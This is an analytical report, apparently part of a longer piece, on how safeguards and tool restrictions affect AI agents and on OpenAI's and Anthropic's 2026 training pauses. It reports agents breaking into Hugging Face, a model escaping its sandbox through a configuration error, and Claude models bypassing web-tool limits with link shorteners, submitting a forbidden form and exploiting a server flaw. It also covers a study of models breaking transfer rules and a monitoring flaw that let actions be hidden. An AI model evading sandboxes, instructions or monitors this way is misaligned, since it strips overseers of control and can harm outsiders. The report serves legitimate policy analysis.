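Safeguards against dangerous requests are a different kind of limit, and they can lower performance on ordinary tasks. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable has more of these safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Fable scored 84.3% and Mythos 88.0%.

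The 3.7-point difference measures the effect of blocking content rather than withholding tools, so it is weak evidence of how much an agent would lose without a network or a shell. It is also an average, which can hide large differences between users. Fable's filters could remove much of the model's value for a security researcher and none for an accountant. If Claude Opus 4.8 answered some of the blocked requests, as it did on FrontierBench, refusing them outright would have made the difference larger.

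### Tool access and rule-breaking

One risk of giving a model tools is that it may break rules it follows in conversation. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, asked two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, to transfer money under a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger sums. With a transfer tool, Llama broke the rules or tried to in 63% of plain requests, and in 85% of requests that described the transfer as something like an internal correction. Mistral's rates were 0% and 76%. They conclude that access to tools drives the violations, but a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer, so the difference from text-only models is partly a result of the test's design. The abstract also reports perfect compliance in text, although Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in 18%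 of cases in two of the categories. Both models are old, and newer ones may behave much better. In July 2026, *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol on office tasks that included a forbidden tool, and neither model used it in any of 840 runs. The two papers used different tasks, so comparing their results doesn't show how much models have improved.

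### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, two of the companies with the most to lose withheld access from their own models, which offers a test of the pressure argument.

OpenAI acted first, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI says elsewhere that this didn't halt all research.

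The second pause came after a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet on 20 September. This time OpenAI stopped both training its most capable models and using them internally with tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October.

Anthropic said in August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In October it cut live internet access across its internal evaluations, moved some public benchmarks offline, and dropped others, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

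| What the company stopped | How long | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs with code execution or internet tools | From July, varying by project | Limited code execution "fairly quickly", then other work case by case |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models planned for release | Two weeks | Training, with wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The run itself |
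| OpenAI: training and internal tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Both, without live internet |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments and external cyber evaluations | Several weeks for the environments | Not specified |
| Anthropic: live internet in internal evaluations | From October | Nothing until it can show that its safeguards are reliable |

OpenAI's models kept their tools when training resumed. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the company's 23 October statement that it had built an "offline world" from a stored copy of the web. Models can still browse, search and use applications there, but they can't reach live sites.

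OpenAI says the stronger security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it doesn't give a sum or a number of lost days. It does give a figure for monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. That computing power is part of what OpenAI needs to let its models keep using tools, rather than a result of withholding access.

OpenAI also used hundreds of billions of tokens to test the new barriers by having its own agents look for ways out, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. The Tribune's report on Anthropic's October restriction mentions no cost.

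### Limits that models got around

A restriction is only worth its drawbacks if it works, and several of these didn't. The model that escaped in September was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for things like logging and authentication, and its testing agents found weaknesses in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

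Softer limits failed in simpler ways. Anthropic found that Claude models had used link-shortening services to get around restrictions on their web tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form even though Anthropic had told it to stop before submitting. Claude Mythos Preview met an error in a university's online analysis tool, found a flaw in one of its scripts and used it to run commands on the server. Access to a web page had given the model control of someone else's computer, which is the sort of reachable capability that Sharkey and colleagues describe.

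Anthropic says the effects were minimal, and that its new detection tools blocked every reported case in its own tests. Outside checks on such claims are limited. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research haven't verified this.

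These failures make the drawbacks of different restrictions harder to compare. Telling a model not to submit a form takes almost no effort, while building a sealed offline copy of the web takes months of engineering. If stronger models find more ways around the easy restrictions, effective ones may take more work to build even as they reduce performance less.

### The pauses as a test of commercial pressure

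OpenAI accepted delays that it described as costly, in a market where rivals release new models every few weeks. This is weak evidence against the strongest version of the pressure argument, in which no company can withhold access while its competitors grant it. It is weak because a company can make up for an 11-day pause, but keeps forgoing value under a permanent restriction.

The order in which OpenAI restored access is more informative. Limited code execution returned first. When training resumed in October, models had browsers and computer-use tools, and only the live internet remained off limits. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI says that training and most evaluation don't need it. So the company kept a restriction for which it had a good substitute, as one would expect if it were trying to limit how much value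 it gave up. But agents can also harm outsiders through the live internet, so a company that cared only about safety might have chosen the same order.

Both companies mainly restricted their own training and testing, not the products they sell. OpenAI built its offline web partly because many of its recent models are meant to power agents such as Dots, which browse the web and use apps for customers. The pressure to grant access should be strongest where customers pay for it, and these restrictions are weak evidence of what either company would do there.

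The timing limits the evidence further. Both companies acted after serious incidents and within a few months of each other, so neither had to restrict access for long before the other did too. A much harder test of the pressure argument would be a company that restricted access before anything had gone wrong and kept the restriction while its rivals gained customers.

The pauses also can't show whether pressure grows with capability, because that would require watching the same restriction across several generations of models. OpenAI's ban on live internet in training could become such a case. The company plans to keep the ban until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but according to Engadget, it hasn't said what those safeguards would be. Without criteria set in advance, outsiders won't be able to tell whether OpenAI lifts the ban because its safeguards have improved or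 because the ban's drawbacks have grown too large.
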